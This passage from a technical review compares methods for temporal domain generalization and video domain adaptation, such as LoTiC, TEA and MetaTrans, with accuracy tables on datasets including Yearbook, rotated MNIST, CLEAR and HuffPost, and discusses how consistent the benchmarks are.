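The theory gives less support for sharing B and A. Separate rank-8 adapters for 15 periods could need up to 120 directions, whereas LoTiC normally has eight. Cai and colleagues prove that the adapters stay close to the directions of the first one, but one of the proof's conditions is that training reduces any component outside those directions, apart from a bounded error, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

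The experiments are more convincing. On Yearbook with DINOv2-B, a pretrained image model, a fixed LoRA adapter reached 86.2% accuracy and LoTiC reached 90.7%. Letting the adapter's B matrix change over time reduced accuracy to 66.7%, and letting its A matrix change reduced it to 48.5%, slightly below chance. This suggests that keeping most of the update fixed helps, but the benefit could come from having fewer changing parameters, regardless of what information they contain.

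On the rotating clusters, LoTiC reached 99.4% with DistilBERT, while its best competitor reached 88.2%. It took 82 seconds to train, compared with 150 to 580 seconds for the methods that forecast the whole adapter and 10 seconds for ordinary LoRA. The form of F_t may suit this test especially well. For example, if

S = [[0, −ω], [ω, 0]]

then exp(tS) is a rotation by the angle ωt, and the clusters also rotate at a constant rate. The match isn't exact, because F_t acts inside a language model and not directly on the points. But a steady rotation is a favourable case for this method, and real changes in language or fashion may not be so regular.

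### Averaging models from different periods

Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*, forecast only how to combine a few existing models. Their method, TEA, works as follows:

1. Train a base model on all past domains together.
2. Fine-tune it on one domain at a time, from the most recent to the earliest, with a penalty on large changes to the weights. This gives one "expert" per period.
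3. Find the few directions in which the experts' weights differ most, and forecast the position of the future domain along each direction.
4. Average the experts' weights, giving more influence to those closest to the forecast.

If d_i is the distance of expert i from the forecast and d_max is the largest such distance, the averaging weight is

α_i = (d_max − d_i)^r / Σ_j (d_max − d_j)^r

With r = 1, three experts at distances 1, 2 and 4 get averaging weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The choice of weights doesn't affect anything the experts have in common, so TEA treats shared parts of the model as fixed without having to identify them.

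The averaging weights are never negative and always sum to 1, so TEA can return to an earlier state or stay near the latest one, but it can't continue a trend beyond the range of its experts. If the experts are linear classifiers with weights of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 on the smile, its averaged weight will be between 0.5 and 0.9, even if the trend points to 0.3. This limit makes TEA safer than an unrestricted forecast when the trend is uncertain, but less useful when a feature's relation to the label is about to reverse.

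Over seven datasets, ordinary training averaged 72.7% on future domains and TEA averaged 75.8%. Much of this gain doesn't require a forecast. The expert for the most recent period averaged 74.1% alone, and an equally weighted average of all the experts reached 74.6%. On Yearbook, the most recent expert improved on ordinary training by 7.0 points, and full TEA added only 0.5 points.

Liu and colleagues also shuffled the training domains, which removes the trend but leaves the benefit of averaging. Accuracy fell by 0.5 points on Yearbook and by 1.6 on FMoW, a Wild-Time dataset of satellite images. So the order of the domains seems to help, but it seems to account for only part of the improvement over ordinary training. Any test of a separation penalty should include simpler methods, since fine-tuning on recent data may provide much of the same benefit.

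Training TEA took on average 1.33 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 7.8 times for LSSAE on the image datasets. The penalty in SYNC would account for little of such extra time, because it only compares the codes within a small batch. The extra time more likely comes from the sequential autoencoder, which must also reconstruct the images.

### Separation by architecture

Some methods for video build the separation into the network. The usual task is to recognise actions in a new collection of videos, given unlabelled videos from that collection and labelled videos from another. This is domain adaptation, which is easier than predicting for an unseen future domain.

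TranSVAE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a variational autoencoder to divide a video into static and dynamic codes. It classifies the action from the dynamic code, which is the opposite of keeping only invariant features. This makes sense because the movement usually defines the action, while the background often differs between datasets.

The drawback is that TranSVAE has up to seven loss terms. In *Return of Frustratingly Easy Unsupervised Video Domain Adaptation*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose a method with two, called MetaTrans. It computes

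F = M₁(x + p) − M₂(x)

where x contains the features of the video frames and p marks their positions in time. M₁ produces a representation of each frame that depends on the order. M₂ receives no positions and averages over the frames, so shuffling the video cannot change its output. The difference F goes to the action classifier and to a domain classifier of the kind used in domain-adversarial training.

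The table gives average accuracy on two benchmarks. UCF-HMDB tests transfer between two general collections of action videos, and Epic-Kitchens tests transfer between kitchens.

| Method | UCF-HMDB | Epic-Kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Training on source videos only | 84.5 | 35.3 |
| TranSVAE | 93.4 | 52.6 |
| MetaTrans | 95.4 | 51.0 |
| Training on labelled target videos | 95.9 | 61.5 |

MetaTrans is 2.0 points better than TranSVAE on one benchmark and 1.6 points worse on the other, so the simpler design loses little or no accuracy. The main advantage of MetaTrans is that it is easier to tune. Wei and colleagues count five separately weighted losses for TranSVAE and fix the weight of one. Trying every combination of ten values for each of the other four weights would take 10,000 training runs, compared with ten for MetaTrans.

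The subtraction itself also appears to help. Without it, MetaTrans fell from 95.4% to 88.7% on UCF-HMDB. Two variants whose static part depended on frame order reached 90.2% and 89.3%. With just the classification and adversarial losses, however, TranSVAE improved by only 1.58% over source-only training. An architecture with two codes therefore isn't enough by itself, and some other part of the design has to determine what goes into each code. These results don't isolate the effect of a mutual-information term, so they don't show whether adding one would improve MetaTrans.

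Subtracting the average over the frames is guaranteed to remove the static part of the features only for some kinds of data. If each frame's features are the sum of a static part and a changing part, s + u_t, subtraction gives u_t − ū, where ū is the average of u_t, and s is removed. But if the features are a product, s·u_t, the result is s(u_t − ū), which still contains s. The theorems behind MetaTrans assume the additive form, but the learned networks may not produce it.

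Applying the same operation to Portraits would remove the wrong part. Averaging a video's frames keeps their shared static content, but averaging the photographs from one decade keeps what is typical of that decade, including its fashions. Subtracting the decade's average might give a more invariant feature, but doing so for a future decade would require forecasting its average.

*Sequential Disentanglement by Extracting Static Information From A Single Sequence Element*, by Berman and colleagues (2024), computes the static code from one element of the sequence. One video frame can't show how the scene will move, so this restriction should keep most of the movement out of the static code. It would do less for evolving domains, because SYNC already computes z_c from a single picture, and a single school photograph can contain many clues to its date.

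### The same benchmark names, different tests

Many of these papers report results on "rotated MNIST", but they use different angles, amounts of data and networks. The table shows accuracy for the main method in each comparison, and for LSSAE where available.

| Comparison | Test | Ordinary training | LSSAE | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYNC | Train up to 90°, test from 130° to 180° | 43.6 | 46.4 | 50.8 |
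| FreKoo++, regular dates | Predict the next domain | 81.4 | 90.2 | 94.5 |
| FreKoo++, irregular dates | Train on the first 70% of about two and a half turns, test on the rest | 93.4 | – | 96.2 |
| TEA | Train on six domains, test on three | 92.1 | 90.4 | 94.5 |
| LoTiC with DINOv2-B | Train from 0° to 252°, test from 270° to 342° | 80.0 | – | 91.4 |

The scores of 50.8% for SYNC and 94.5% for TEA can't be used to judge which is better, because LSSAE scores 46.4% in one comparison and about 90% in two others. In the FreKoo++ test with irregular dates, the digits turn through more than a full circle during training, so training already covers most of the test angles, and a method that can represent a repeating cycle has an advantage. In SYNC's test, by contrast, the test angles never appear in training.

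TEA's results also change when other researchers run it. On Yearbook, it gained 7.5 points over ordinary training in its original paper, which used a small convolutional network, but lost 0.6 points in the LoTiC experiments, which used DINOv2-B. The LoTiC experiments trained on photographs from before 1970 and tested on every year up to 2013, so a model adapted to the latest training years may soon be out of date. The fine-tuning procedure was also different, and it isn't clear which change matters most.

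### Larger datasets and pretrained models

The experiments by Liu and colleagues include the best available evidence on whether sequential autoencoders work beyond small benchmarks. Besides Wild-Time, the experiments used CLEAR-10 and CLEAR-100, which are collections of dated photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The table shows average accuracy on future domains.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | LSSAE | TEA |
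|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 88.5 | 92.1 | 96.0 |
| FMoW | 59.8 | 48.7 | 62.5 |
| CLEAR-10 | 81.2 | 55.7 | 83.2 |
| CLEAR-100 | 63.2 | 39.4 | 67.0 |

LSSAE improves on ordinary training for Yearbook but is 11 to 25 points worse on the three larger datasets. Liu and colleagues trained the full method, so they conclude that limited computing power doesn't explain the gap. LSSAE may do worse because reconstructing detailed photographs takes up capacity that classification needs. MISTS and SYNC have the same kind of reconstruction objective, and penalizing overlap between their codes would not free that capacity. They might still do better than LSSAE because their classifiers also receive dynamic features, but this needs testing.

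DRAIN also had little success at this scale. On the five larger datasets, Liu and colleagues applied it only to the classifier, because forecasting the whole network required too much computing power. It beat ordinary incremental training on FMoW but not on the two CLEAR datasets or the two text datasets from Wild-Time.

LoTiC has the most relevant results for large pretrained models. The next table compares it with ordinary LoRA training on all past data and with incremental training, which updates one adapter on each domain in turn, from earliest to latest. The HuffPost task is to predict the topic of a news headline, and the arXiv task is to predict the subject of a scientific paper from its title.

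| Dataset | Pretrained model | All past data | Incremental | LoTiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | DINOv2-L (0.3 billion weights) | 87.5 | 89.1 | 93.9 |
| HuffPost | DistilBERT (66 million) | 70.8 | 70.9 | 71.6 |
| HuffPost | Qwen3 (0.6 billion) | 69.3 | 68.2 | 72.1 |
| HuffPost | LLaMA-3 (8 billion) | 80.7 | 80.5 | 81.0 |
| arXiv | DistilBERT (66 million) | 45.9 | 43.1 | 48.2 |
| arXiv | Qwen3 (0.6 billion) | 46.8 | 45.5 | 51.6 |
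| arXiv | LLaMA-3 (8 billion) | 56.5 | 58.2 | 57.4 |

On HuffPost, switching from DistilBERT to LLaMA-3 improves accuracy by about ten points without modeling time. LoTiC then adds 0.3 points, which is within the variation between its three runs. On arXiv, with the largest model, simple incremental training does better than LoTiC. A mutual-information penalty would presumably also help less with a strong pretrained model, because such a model may leave less for any temporal method to improve.

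Meta released LLaMA-3 in 2024, so its original training data probably included text from the "future" years covered by the HuffPost test (2016 to 2018) and the arXiv test (2017 to 2022). This doesn't favour any one adaptation method, but it makes the test less like predicting an unseen period. It can't fully explain the small gains, because LoTiC raised LLaMA-3's score for overlap with the true next sentence from 12.2 to 14.3 out of 100 on a task of continuing news articles from 2018 to 2021. A stricter test would use only data from after the pretrained model's training cutoff.
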